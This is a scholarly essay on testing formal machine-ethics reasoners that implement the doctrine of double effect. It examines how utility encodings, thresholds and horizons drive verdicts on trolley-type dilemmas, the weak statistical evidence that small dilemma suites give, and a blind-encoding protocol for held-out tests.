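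A score of 0 for survival is hard to defend within the doctrine, whose standard example of a good effect is saving a life. If survival never counted as good, HERA would also reverse its verdict in the boat case and could not permit any rescue whose only benefit was survival. Lindner and colleagues score deaths and survivals the same way in both cases, which suggests they did not tune these numbers to each case.

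A designer can remove the dependence on where zero is set by scoring changes instead of states. The score of a change is the utility with the action minus the utility without it. If deaths score −1 each and survival scores 0, saving the five counts as 0 − (−5) = 5 and killing the one as −1 − 0 = −1, for a total of 4. With HERA's published utilities, the same calculation gives 10 − 2 = 8, which is also positive.

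### The threshold and the time horizon

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord score each death −1 and everything else 0, so nothing in their model has a positive utility. They require the net utility of an action to exceed a positive threshold γ, which they set at 0.5:

Σ (utility at y of the states the action starts − utility at y of the states it ends) > γ

The sum runs over every moment y after the action, up to a time horizon H.

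Taken literally, this formula doesn't count prevented deaths. Switching the trolley starts the state in which P₃, the person on the side track, is dead, but it doesn't end the deaths of the two people on the main track, because they never died. The sum would then be negative and the program would have to forbid the switch, but it permits the switch. The paper doesn't explain how prevented deaths enter the sum. However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compute the net utility by simulating each scenario with and without the action, so the program probably compares the two outcomes, which amounts to treating a prevented death as one that the action ends.

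On this reading, the switch saves two people and kills one, for a net gain of −1 − (−2) = 1. If the program counts a single moment after all the deaths would have happened, the switch passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 1, because the gain must be strictly greater than the threshold. At a threshold of 1, the switch would pass if it saved three people instead of two. The threshold is meaningful only relative to the score for each death. If each death scored −2, the original switch would pass at a threshold of 1.

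If the program counts enough moments, any lasting net gain will exceed the threshold. The program counts each death again at every later moment, because the person is still dead. A net gain of 1 at each moment therefore exceeds a threshold of 100 after 101 moments. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the horizon a "knob" and write that increasing it gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of the clauses against bad intentions and harmful means, which then have to hold at more moments. But the proportionality clause becomes easier to satisfy for any action with a lasting net gain. Dividing the sum by the number of moments would prevent this.

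A short horizon creates a different problem. In the simulations the trolley moves one position per moment and would reach the two people on the main track at moments 4 and 5. If the bystander switches it at moment 3, it reaches P₃ at moment 6. If the bystander pushes P₃ onto the main track instead, it reaches P₃ at moment 3. Suppose each death counts from the moment the trolley arrives:

| Horizon H | Switch: gain at this moment | Switch: total | Push: gain at this moment | Push: total |
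|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and a horizon of 4 or 5, the proportionality clause alone permits the switch and forbids the push. These are the expected verdicts, but they would depend on the trolley reaching P₃ sooner in one scenario than in the other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that only the clause on means separates the scenarios. On this calculation, that result requires a horizon of at least 6.

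The tradition does not supply a threshold. Aquinas, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that self-defence is unlawful if a man uses "more than necessary violence". This standard compares an act with milder ways of reaching the same end, whereas both programs add up the effects of one act. A dilemma with only two options cannot reveal the difference, but suppose the bystander could also stop the trolley harmlessly with a brake. HERA's version of the doctrine would still permit throwing the switch and killing the one person, since the sum would be 4 as before. The clause requiring the action to be unavoidable might rule this out, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord omit it from their formal version.

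### One lie, two explanations

HERA forbids the eldercare robot's lie to Mr. Smith whether the designer assigns the −1 to Mr. Smith's false belief or to the lie itself. The explanation changes, though, because a different condition fails in each model. With the −1 on the false belief, the robot IMMANUEL can say that lying is forbidden because it uses a bad means. With the −1 on the lie, it would have to say that lying is bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues suggest that conversations with the robot can help people reflect on their own moral views. For that purpose, the explanation matters as much as the verdict.

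Moving the −1 also changes a verdict under HERA's Pareto principle, which depends only on consequences. The principle permits both options when the false belief is bad. When only the act is bad, lying has a good consequence and no bad ones, so it dominates refraining, and the principle forbids the robot to refrain from lying.

The size of the harm hardly matters to the doctrine's verdict. Any negative utility for the false belief makes it a harmful means, even if the lie would save a thousand lives. Even a minor discomfort counts as a harm. Suppose the robot honestly persuades Mr. Smith to exercise, and the designer gives the exercise a utility of −1 because Mr. Smith dislikes it. HERA would forbid this persuasion too, because the exercise is a means to his health. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their models do not represent whether the person harmed also receives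 a compensating benefit.

### Where the intentions come from

Lindner and colleagues list the bystander's intentions by hand, because they think the agent "clearly" intends to prevent the five deaths. If a designer added the one person's death to the list, perhaps because he is the bystander's enemy, HERA would forbid the same movement with the same results. The doctrine should work this way for people, who may have such motives, but a robot whose only intentions are those its designer listed has no hidden motive that the list could get wrong.

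Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the intention from a duty. They stipulate that the agent ought to save the two people on the main track. If the agent knows its situation and believes it has this duty, they use a rule of their logic to infer that it intends to save both. They would prefer to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they argue that stipulating it is closer to experiments in which researchers explicitly ask people to save the group.

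The wording of the duty can affect whether an action meets the proportionality clause. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the agent's intended good effect should be enough to satisfy the clause without counting any other good effects. If the duty is to save both people, the net gain is 1 after counting all the deaths. If the duty is to save only the first, the rescue of the second no longer counts and the gain falls to 0.

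Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, though they leave open how motives turn into intentions. They reject the simpler idea of inferring intentions from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most rational people don't intend to win it because they know they probably can't.

A reasoner can also infer intentions from a general list of goals. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action. Their system, JUNO, which contains a HERA reasoner, therefore uses one list of goals for all actions. It counts a consequence as a goal of an action if the consequence is on the list and the action causes it. They use this method for a reasoner based on Kant's ethics, but it could also work for double effect.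 With the goals "nobody dies" and "Mr. Smith is healthy", and with absences allowed as goals, the method reproduces the intentions that Lindner and colleagues wrote by hand for the switch, boat and lying cases.

This convention leaves the designer less freedom than a separate list for each action. Under it, the agent never intends harm unless harm is on the list. The same is true of intentions that follow from duties. Such a program always satisfies the clause against bad intentions on an ordinary trolley case, so we learn little when it passes.

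### The smart home

Some utilities change with the circumstances. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives the example "The Smart Home that would not evacuate". The utility is −1 for having the lights on, −1 for people leaving the house, and 10 for people being safe. Being able to see has a utility of 0 or 2, depending on the context. People can see in daylight or with the lights on, an evacuation works only if they can see, and in a fire they are safe only if they leave. The example's version of double effect requires a positive net balance and forbids intending negative consequences.

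Suppose a fire starts in the dark and the home considers one action at a time. If seeing is worth 2, turning on the lights has a balance of −1 + 2 = 1, and the doctrine permits it. If seeing is worth 0, perhaps because the residents are usually asleep at that hour, the balance is −1 and the doctrine forbids it. Trying to evacuate in the dark gets nobody out, so its balance isn't positive either, and the home does nothing. The designer could fix this by treating the lights and the evacuation as a single action, with a balance of −1 + 0 − 1 + 10 = 8.

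HERA's full version of the doctrine would forbid the evacuation even in daylight. Leaving the house has a negative utility and is a means to safety, so it violates the fourth condition. Raising the value of safety from 10 to 1,000 would not change the verdict, but raising the value of leaving from −1 to 0 would. Dennis and colleagues assign leaving no negative utility during a fire, but their case study uses utilitarian and Kantian reasoners, so they did not need the change to satisfy a rule against harmful means.

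JUNO changes utilities with context specifications, each of which pairs a logical description of a context with the values that apply in it. In one example, being able to see is worth 10 by default and 0 at night. If two contexts can hold at once, they must agree on any value that both set. This prevents contradictions but doesn't limit the number of contexts, so a designer could define a separate context for each case in a test suite and go back to choosing utilities case by case.

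The value of a child's video game differs between two models of the smart home. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), a mother has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents. The home can turn on a video game to keep her child quiet, turn it on and also remind her about the presents, or do nothing. Playing the game counts as bad for the child, so under the principle of double effect the home must do nothing. In the later case study by Dennis and colleagues, playing in the evening is good for children and has no negative utility. With that value, the game is no longer a harmful means, and HERA could permit the home to turn it on.

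Parents disagree about screen time, so a designer could defend either value. Bentzen and colleagues propose using formal verification to check that a model "conforms to our intuitions about ethical action". This is a sensible way to set up a home for a particular family, but it does not test the doctrine.

### Reporting a sensitivity range

Designers can show how much a verdict depends on a number by reporting its sensitivity range, the set of values over which the verdict stays the same while everything else in the model stays fixed. Some ranges for the examples above are:

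| Value that varies | Chosen value | Verdict | Range over which the verdict holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA, switch: survival of the five | 5 | Permissible | Above 1 |
| HERA, switch: death of the one | −1 | Permissible | Above −5 |
| HERA, lying: false belief | −1 | Forbidden | Below 0 |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, switch at one late moment: threshold | 0.5 | Permissible | Above 0 and below 1 |
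| Dennis, turning on the lights: being able to see | 2 | Permissible | Above 1 |

A verdict is robust if its range includes the values that people can defend, and even a wide range may leave some of them out. The range for the false belief has no lower limit but excludes 0, which is the value someone would choose if they thought a well-meant false belief harmless. The range for the survival of the five includes every value at which the good of saving five lives outweighs the bad of one death, so only a designer who gives survival little or no value would fall outside it.

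Giving a separate range for each number can also mislead when several numbers are uncertain. In HERA's switch model, the utility of the five surviving could fall from 5 to 2, or the utility of the one dying could fall from −1 to −4, without changing the verdict. If both changed, the sum would be −2 and HERA would forbid the switch. It is therefore better to report the condition that links the two utilities, which is that their sum must be greater than zero. For Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clause, the condition is that the gain per moment times the number of moments must exceed the threshold, if the gain is constant.

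HERA already has a way to combine several sets of values. In the Cake or Death example, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits an action, and Lindner and colleagues call the sum the belief in permissibility. A designer could do the same for the switch case with two models, one in which survival is worth 5 and one in which it is worth 0. If their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the belief that throwing the switch is permissible is 0.75. But this figure depends on probabilities that the designer also chooses, and readers cannot tell from it which value changes the verdict, so a report should also list the models.

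Readers can calculate some ranges themselves by running a published model with different utilities and recording where the verdict changes. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II*, a set of teaching materials, directs students to a public code repository with implementations in Python and Prolog, along with HERA tutorials. Comparing entirely different encodings takes more work, because the reader has to write them first.

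### Whether only the order of values matters

In the switch case, HERA's utilitarian principle gives the same verdict for any utilities that rank five deaths below one, as long as lives count equally. A designer may therefore say that the numbers only express an order. This is nearly true of the doctrine in that case too, because the sum has only two terms, but the doctrine's verdict also depends on where zero falls in the order. Scoring survival 0 still ranks five deaths below one death and one death below survival, but it reverses the doctrine's verdict.

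With three or more terms, knowing the order of the utilities is not enough to determine whether an action passes. Suppose an action saves several people, with a utility of 10, and has two side effects, a death at −6 and an injury at −2. The sum is 2, so the action passes HERA's fifth condition. If the injury scores −5 instead, it is still less bad than the death, and the rescue is still the largest item, but the sum is −1 and the action fails. A threshold above zero creates the same problem even with two terms, as the comparison of two lives with one showed.

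Bonnemains and colleagues try to do without numbers altogether. In their model, a negative fact is proportional to a positive one if its importance is lower than or close to that of the positive fact. They admit that such judgements depend on "common sense" and "personal convictions", and that nobody can settle them once and for all. The designer must also extend the relation from single facts to sets of facts, for which they offer two criteria:

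- Each-for-one: every negative fact is proportional to at least one positive fact.
- One-for-each: for every positive fact, at least one negative fact is proportional to it.

These criteria give different verdicts on the drone that pursues its military target while a missile harms civilians. The positive facts are that the drone is undamaged, it reaches its goal and a strategic factory is safe. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. The action therefore passes the each-for-one criterion and fails the one-for-each criterion, even though both calculations order the facts in the same way.

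Neither criterion is a good general account of proportionality. Under one-for-each, an extra benefit can make a harm disproportionate. The action fails because the drone also survives, but it would pass if the factory's safety were its only good effect. Under each-for-one, the same benefit can justify any number of harms. If one death is proportional to saving five people, then so are ten deaths, if they are entered as ten separate facts.

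The order is also open to dispute. Bonnemains and colleagues rank any harm to humans as worse than any loss of goods in their utilitarian model, but treat harm to the civilians as proportional to saving a factory in their double-effect model. The two assumptions are compatible if "close to" is defined loosely enough, but a designer could reasonably apply the stricter ranking in both models. The harm would then not be proportional to any of the three benefits, and the doctrine would forbid the drone to pursue its target under either criterion.

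## How much a handful of dilemmas can show

A reasoner can match the expected verdicts on a few dilemmas by luck, even if its designer had no freedom to choose the rule or the encodings. A program that tosses a fair coin to choose between "permissible" and "forbidden" matches all n expected verdicts with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 for the switch and footbridge cases, and 1 in 64 for six cases.

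A designer who can try several encodings is more likely to find one that matches by luck. Suppose a designer tries eight ways of encoding the whole suite, each no better than tossing a coin for every case, and publishes one that matches. With two cases, the chance that at least one of the eight matches is 1 − (3/4)⁸, or about 90%. With six cases, it is about 12%. A longer suite therefore makes a lucky match less likely, as long as the designer can't adjust each case separately.

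### From a perfect score to an error rate

Beating a coin is a low standard. Anyone who wants to use a reasoner needs to know how often it goes wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict on a proportion p of some population of cases, and a tester draws n of them at random, none of which the designer used. The chance that the reasoner gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

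p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, all matched | Chance that a coin matches them all | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 78% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 39% |
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 15% |
| 59 | 1 in 576 quadrillion | 5% |

The bound is the highest error rate compatible with the result, not an estimate of the actual rate. A reasoner that matches two cases out of two may be perfect, but it could also be wrong about three-quarters of the population. The third and fourth rows show how far apart the two standards are. Nineteen matches rule out coin-flipping beyond reasonable doubt, but the reasoner could still err once in every seven cases.

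A single failure raises the bound a lot. If a reasoner fails one case out of six, the bound is 58%. If its designer leaves that case out and reports a perfect score on the other five, the bound appears to be 45%. In the same way, the suites that omit the loop case may make the doctrine of double effect look more accurate than it is, but only if the loop case has a correct verdict and that verdict is "permissible".

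### Variants of one story

Even these weak bounds are too optimistic for a set of trolley cases. They assume that the designer did not know the test cases in advance, but the switch and footbridge cases are already well known. They also assume that the cases were drawn at random from a population, and nobody has said what population the trolley cases come from. For an eldercare robot, the relevant population might be all the decisions it faces in a year, hardly any of which involve a death. A perfect score on trolley cases puts no limit on the robot's error rate across those decisions.

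The cases also resemble each other too closely to count separately. If a reasoner that handles one variant is certain to handle the rest, nineteen variants count as one case and the bound is 95%. When the results are less closely linked, survey statisticians count n cases as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between the results on any two cases. With r = 0.5, nineteen cases count as 1.9. The formula concerns the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the bound, but it shows how little evidence similar cases can add.

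Similar cases also share code. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord build both of their simulations on one formalisation of the basic trolley story, with 39 formulae for the switch and 38 for the push. A mistake in the shared part would affect both results.

The switch and footbridge cases require opposite verdicts, so a program that permits everything or forbids everything gets exactly one of them right. A contrasting pair therefore tests one distinction better than two unrelated cases would, but it doesn't show how the program handles promises or medical consent.

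### How people judged the trolley cases

The calculations so far take the expected verdicts for granted. The largest early study of them is Hauser, Cushman and colleagues' *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). About 5,000 website visitors, from 120 countries but mostly from English-speaking ones, judged dilemmas from a set of 19 scenarios. Each visitor read three dilemmas and one control question with an easy answer. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who failed the control. For their main comparisons, they used only the first dilemma each person saw, so that answers to earlier dilemmas could not affect these comparisons.

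They analysed four scenarios, including the switch and the footbridge. In the third, a version of the loop case, a man called Ned can turn the train onto a side track for a while, where the body of a heavy man will slow it and give the five time to escape. The fourth adds a heavy object behind the man. The object slows the train, so the man's death is only a side effect. The table compares the answers with the verdicts of the doctrine and of two cruder rules, one that forbids pushing people into danger and one that only counts lives.

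| Case | Judged permissible (95% interval) | Doctrine of double effect | Rule against pushing | Rule that counts lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% (87–91) | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Footbridge | 11% (9–13) | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Loop, the man slows the train | 56% (53–59) | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Loop, an object slows the train | 72% (69–74) | Permits | Permits | Permits |

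If the majority's answer is the expected verdict, the doctrine and the rule that counts lives each match three of the four cases, and the rule against pushing matches all four. Hauser and colleagues point out that the contrast between the switch and the footbridge fits at least three distinctions: between means and side effects, between redirecting a threat and introducing a new one, and between physical contact and action at a distance. A designer therefore cannot tell from a match on that pair which of these distinctions the program ought to contain.

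Their evidence for the doctrine is the difference between the last two rows. Both agents throw a switch, and the numbers of lives are the same, but 16 percentage points more people permit the action when an object slows the train. The rule against pushing can't explain this difference. The doctrine therefore seems to describe something in how people judge, although most people disagree with its verdict on the loop case. A designer who reduces these percentages to "permissible" and "forbidden" discards the best evidence for the doctrine.

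Scoring by average agreement changes the order only slightly. With the four cases weighted equally, the doctrine matches 73.5% of the answers, the rule against pushing matches 76.5%, and the rule that counts lives matches 57%. No program that gives one fixed verdict per case could match more than 76.5%, because the respondents disagree with one another.

The loop verdict may also depend on who is surveyed. Among men, 49% said Ned could permissibly throw the switch, compared with 61% of women. Among people in their twenties, 48% did. Figures this close to half could fall on either side by chance, but a designer who surveyed a room of young male programmers might well have recorded the opposite expected verdict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite this scenario as one that empirical studies deem permissible, which is a strong claim when 56% of respondents permitted it.

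They also cite the study as showing that people's choices adhered to the doctrine whatever the order of the dilemmas. That holds for the switch and the footbridge, but only 5.8% of the people who saw both loop scenarios in one session judged them differently, presumably because the texts look so alike. The researchers later wrote to people who had seen just one loop scenario and answered as the doctrine would. Of the 207 who replied, on average 20 weeks after the first question, 33% drew the doctrine's distinction. So how many people draw it depends heavily on how researchers ask.

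Respondents may be judging a different case from the one the designer encodes. The researchers examined the justifications of 597 people who had said that flipping the switch was permissible but pushing the man was not. They set aside 267 because the answer was blank or added an assumption to the story, for example that a man's body can't stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. Someone who believes that the body won't stop the train has a good reason to forbid the push without appealing to any doctrine, because in a causal model of that person's story, pushing the man saves nobody.

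### When a few items carry the result

In moral psychology, a general claim has already failed because of a few test items. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the agent causes someone serious bodily harm other than by deflecting an existing threat, with "impersonal" ones like the switch. People took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it. Greene's group read this as a sign that approval requires deliberate reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

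*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) examined the same data dilemma by dilemma. Some of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, so almost everybody rejected it at once, which lowered the average time for saying no. The effect disappeared when the reanalysis left out dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the action.

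Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the effect was an artefact and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work", but maintained that his theory still had support. A later experiment had found that doing a distracting task while judging dilemmas slowed people's approvals of harm but not their rejections. That effect also appeared when his group analysed the results by dilemma.

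Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, used better materials, with 24 scenarios that each had a personal and an impersonal version of nearly the same length. They used the scenario, rather than the participant, as the unit of analysis. As expected, people approved less of personal killing in 20 of the 24 scenarios, and the overall result held whichever single scenario was removed. The result for response times held in only 75% of such checks. People answered the personal dilemmas faster than the impersonal ones, the reverse of what the reanalysed 2001 data showed. Moore and colleagues attributed this reversal to the original personal dilemmas having been longer and more complex.

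The statistical point behind this is older. Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that psychologists who test people on a list of words have sampled words as well as people, and must allow for both if they want to draw conclusions about language in general. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same case for social psychology in 2012. If n people each judge the same m dilemmas, the squared standard error of the average judgement is

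σ²(dilemmas)/m + σ²(people)/n + σ²(remainder)/(mn)

where each σ² is the variance from that source. Recruiting more people shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first as it was. If approval varies from dilemma to dilemma with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over four dilemmas has a standard error of at least 10 points, even with a million respondents.

A formal ethical reasoner returns the same verdict on an encoding however often one runs it, so the cases are the only sample. A reader can still use the psychologists' check of removing one case at a time. In each of the three suites considered here, only one case distinguishes the doctrine of double effect from its best-known rival. Removing the footbridge from the suite of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leaves only the switch, where the doctrine agrees with a rule that counts lives. Removing it from the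 suite of Berreby and colleagues also leaves the two rules in agreement, because both forbid turning the train towards the larger group. In HERA, the distinguishing case is the lie to Mr. Smith, the only one of its three main dilemmas in which the doctrine forbids what the utilitarian principle favours.

### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers who wrote logics for commonsense reasoning had a similar experience in the 1980s. They wanted a program to assume that things stay the same unless something changes them, so that nobody had to list everything an action leaves unchanged. Their logics did this by favoring interpretations of a story with no unnecessary exceptions to what is normally true. The method worked on simple examples, such as concluding that a bird can fly unless it is known to be a penguin.

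In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, published a story of three steps. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Everyone concludes that Fred dies. The logics could not, because the story has two interpretations that they treated as equally good:

- The gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot ends Fred's life. The exception to persistence is that Fred stops being alive.
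- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives the shot. The exception is that the gun stops being loaded.

Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so the logics had no reason to prefer the first interpretation.

Several researchers proposed fixing this by preferring interpretations in which changes happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded and Fred dies. But this preference gave a strange answer to another story, discussed by Henry Kautz, in which a driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. A program that postpones every change concludes that the car was stolen just before the driver returned, although nothing in the story indicates when the theft took place. The preference for late changes gave the right answer about Fred, but for a reason that didn't apply to the stolen car.

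More repairs and more counterexamples followed. In the 1990s Erik Sandewall criticised judging a logic by whether it handled a few such stories, and worked instead on establishing the class of problems for which each logic is correct. Two of the double-effect programs rely on the event calculus, which belongs to the same line of research, so the designers of ethical reasoners had a precedent in closely related work.

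One story was enough to refute the claim that these logics handle ordinary change, though their earlier successes had given little reason to believe it. The refutation held because nobody doubts that Fred dies, and because Hanks and McDermott wrote out the formulae, so no one could blame the failure on a misreading of the story. A failure on the loop case is less decisive because a supporter of the doctrine can propose another encoding or reject the expected verdict, as almost half of Hauser's respondents would.

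### Suites as demonstrations and regression tests

Designers have a good reply to most of this criticism. They can say that a suite of dilemmas is meant to show that something can be done, for which one example is enough. It was never a measure of accuracy, so statistical bounds are beside the point. Once a program has used a general definition to separate the switch case from the footbridge case, a thousand more cases would not make it any clearer that this is possible.

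Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's work supports this reply. Their logic extends first-order logic, for which no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows, so it was worth testing whether their theorem prover would finish at all. Two cases are adequate evidence that it can finish. Each simulation took about a second or less, and the check on means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

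Familiar cases even have an advantage here, because readers who know them can follow the encoding and see what the program adds. Hauser and colleagues defend artificial dilemmas because they let the experimenter change one feature at a time, much as vision researchers use black and white gratings instead of landscapes. A designer can likewise use a matched pair of dilemmas to learn which clause of the rule makes the verdicts differ.

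Suites of dilemmas are also useful as regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change to check that the software still behaves as it did before. Programmers must know the expected answers in advance to notice any departure from them. Nallur describes a robot that weighs the consequences of its actions under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and warns that a small mistake in the code for its utilities could completely reverse its priorities, even if the program remains valid. Rerunning a few standard dilemmas would catch many such mistakes.

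How far this defence applies depends on what each paper claims. It covers Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's statement that they simulated scenarios psychologists had used on human subjects, and Lindner and colleagues' choice to run dilemmas on which their principles disagree. It does not cover Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's further claim that one can use their framework to build autonomous systems that comply with the doctrine, or to verify that an existing system complies, because compliance has to hold in situations a system meets later. They acknowledge this gap. They write that their present logic cannot express the question whether an agent would comply in all situations, and they describe their sketches for applying the doctrine to other kinds of system as preliminary.

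The defence also does not cover the general practice that Nallur reports, of counting a program as a successful implementation of ethics if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. Nallur's own standard is stricter. He calls a rule-based agent "ethically complete" only if it can deal with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate, but a suite that the designer chose contains only anticipated situations.

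### Whether dilemmas can serve as ground truth

A more radical objection is that a larger suite would not help. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data with correct answers and a measure of how well a program reproduces them. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake, because philosophers design them to have no right answer. Philosophers use dilemmas to vary a situation until people's intuitions change, and then ask which feature made the difference. In his view, Foot's trolley case shows only that if you have certain intuitions, then some principle explains why you have them.

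When a benchmark does supply an answer, the answer usually comes from a survey. LaCroix's main target is the Moral Machine, a website that collected nearly 40 million responses about whom a self-driving car should spare. A program whose choices match the average response has reproduced a sociological fact, and he fears that researchers and companies will come to call it ethical. Having so many responses makes the average more precise but does not make it a moral fact.

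LaCroix grants that public opinion would be the best standard available if there were no moral facts. But he thinks this is irrelevant, because many researchers write as though they were measuring ethics rather than opinion. He also accepts that dilemmas have legitimate uses in machine ethics, as long as researchers know what they are measuring.

One step in his argument is hasty. He first says that a dilemma has no clear solution by design, then corrects himself and says that it poses an inherently difficult problem, but a difficult problem can have a right answer. Philosophers who argue about the loop case mostly believe that it has one, and 89% agreement on each of the first two cases suggests that at least these are not hard for most people. Agreement doesn't prove that the majority is right, but it shows that trolley cases differ widely in how contested they are, and that a tester could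 leave out the contested ones.

Whether the objection applies also depends on what the designer claims. To show that a program makes ethical decisions, a designer needs test verdicts that are morally correct, and LaCroix is right that a dilemma's fame does not make its expected verdict correct. The objection does not apply to the narrower claim that the program follows the doctrine of double effect, because the verdicts then only have to be correct according to the doctrine. People who understand the doctrine can say that it forbids the push even if they think the doctrine is mistaken. Two matching verdicts are still only weak evidence for this narrower claim.

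## Testing on held-out cases

Designers can get better evidence from held-out cases, which other people withhold until the designers have fixed the rule and the encoding conventions. Machine learning researchers routinely set aside part of their data for such tests. Their data are already in a form the program can read, but a moral dilemma starts as a story that somebody has to encode, and that person can still choose an encoding that makes the rule give the expected answer.

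### Why hiding the verdict is not enough

Suppose a colleague gives the designer a new story but withholds the expected verdict. In the story, five miners will drown unless somebody blocks a pipe, and only a sixth miner is large enough to block it. The designer can guess that most people would forbid pushing him in. Most people agree about the switch and footbridge cases, so anyone who shares the majority's intuitions will usually guess the verdict on a similar case.

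The designer also knows how the program responds to each encoding. In HERA, the event "the miner blocks the pipe" counts as a harmful means if its utility is −1 but not if it is 0. A designer who guesses the verdict correctly can therefore choose an encoding that produces it, without having seen the verdict.

Blind encoding therefore requires someone who knows neither the expected verdict nor how the rule behaves. Since blind encoders can often guess the verdict, it matters more that they don't know the rule. Someone who thinks the push is wrong but doesn't know how the program uses utilities cannot reliably encode the case to get the answer "forbidden".

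Encoders can still introduce some bias, since Knobe's work on the side-effect effect suggests that they may describe an act in more harmful terms if they condemn it. It would help to split the work, so that one person writes the variables and equations and another assigns utilities to a shuffled list of events from many stories. The second person would see "a man blocks a pipe" but not the five lives that depend on it. After the test, the organisers can ask the encoders to guess the rule, as researchers in some drug trials ask patients which treatment they think they received. If most encoders guess correctly, the blinding failed.

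### A protocol

A full test needs a designer, people who write cases, a panel that judges them, encoders, and an organiser outside the project:

1. The designer fixes the rule, the program code and a manual of encoding conventions, and states which domain the reasoner is for.
2. People who have not seen the program write stories from that domain in ordinary language. The panel judges each story, and the organiser keeps the verdicts.
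3. The encoders learn the manual on practice cases. At least two of them encode each test case independently, without knowing the rule or the verdicts.
4. The organiser runs the program once on every encoding.
5. The organiser reports the result for every case, including failures, cases on which the encoders' models lead to different verdicts, and cases that nobody could encode.

The manual must cover everything the program needs, and encoders asked to list the agent's intentions may guess that the doctrine of double effect is being tested. HERA partly solves this because its utilitarian, Pareto and double-effect principles all use the same kind of model, which encoders can fill in without knowing which principle is being tested. The organiser can then run all three principles on the same encodings and check whether double effect does better than the other two on cases where they give different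 verdicts.

Running the program only once keeps the designer from revising it in response to the results. If it crashes and the designer has to repair it, the report should give the results from before and after the repair.

Cases that nobody could encode should still count toward the total number of test cases. HERA's variables are either true or false, so a story about a 30% risk of death may have no faithful encoding. If the organiser left such stories out, the score would cover only the cases that the program can represent.

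### Two encoders and one case

Suppose the domain is eldercare and one of the stories is about a Mrs. Jones, who has stopped taking her heart medicine because she hates the taste. A robot can mix it into her yoghurt without telling her. If it does, she will stay well, and otherwise she will fall ill. Both encoders give the act a utility of 0, her health 5 and the deception −1, and both write that the robot intends the act and her health. Their equations differ:

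- Encoder A: d := a₁ (she takes the medicine unknowingly, −1) and h := d (she stays well, 5)
- Encoder B: t := a₁ (she takes the medicine, 0), k := a₁ (the robot deceives her, −1) and h := t (she stays well, 5)

In encoder A's model, setting d to false makes h false, so the deception is a harmful means and HERA forbids the act. In encoder B's model, Mrs. Jones still takes her medicine when k is set to false, so the deception is a side effect. The utilities sum to −1 + 5 = 4, and HERA permits the act.

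The manual may resolve this disagreement. If it requires an equation for every dependence that the story states or clearly implies, encoder B should have written t := a₁ ∧ k, because Mrs. Jones would presumably refuse the yoghurt if she knew what was in it. That equation makes the deception a means again. A third person who knows neither the rule nor the verdict can make this correction before the run. If the story had not said why she stopped taking the medicine, both models would be acceptable. A designer working alone might have thought of the lie to Mr. Smith and never considered encoder B's version.

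Now suppose there are 20 cases with these results:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both encodings lead to the expected verdict | 11 |
| Neither does | 3 |
| Only one does | 4 |
| Nobody could encode the case | 2 |

The reasoner's score lies between 11 and 15 out of 20 (55% to 75%). A designer who picked the higher-scoring encoding of each disputed case and dropped the two cases that nobody could encode would report 15 out of 18, or 83%.

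### How far encoders agree

In this example, the two encoders' models lead to the same verdict in 14 of the 18 encoded cases, or 78%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each encoder's models lead to "permissible" half the time, two unrelated encoders would agree on half the cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance pₑ:

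κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Comparing verdicts instead of models makes sense here because encoders who choose different variables but always reach the same verdict leave the designer nothing to exploit. A low kappa means the manual leaves encoders with choices that affect the results.

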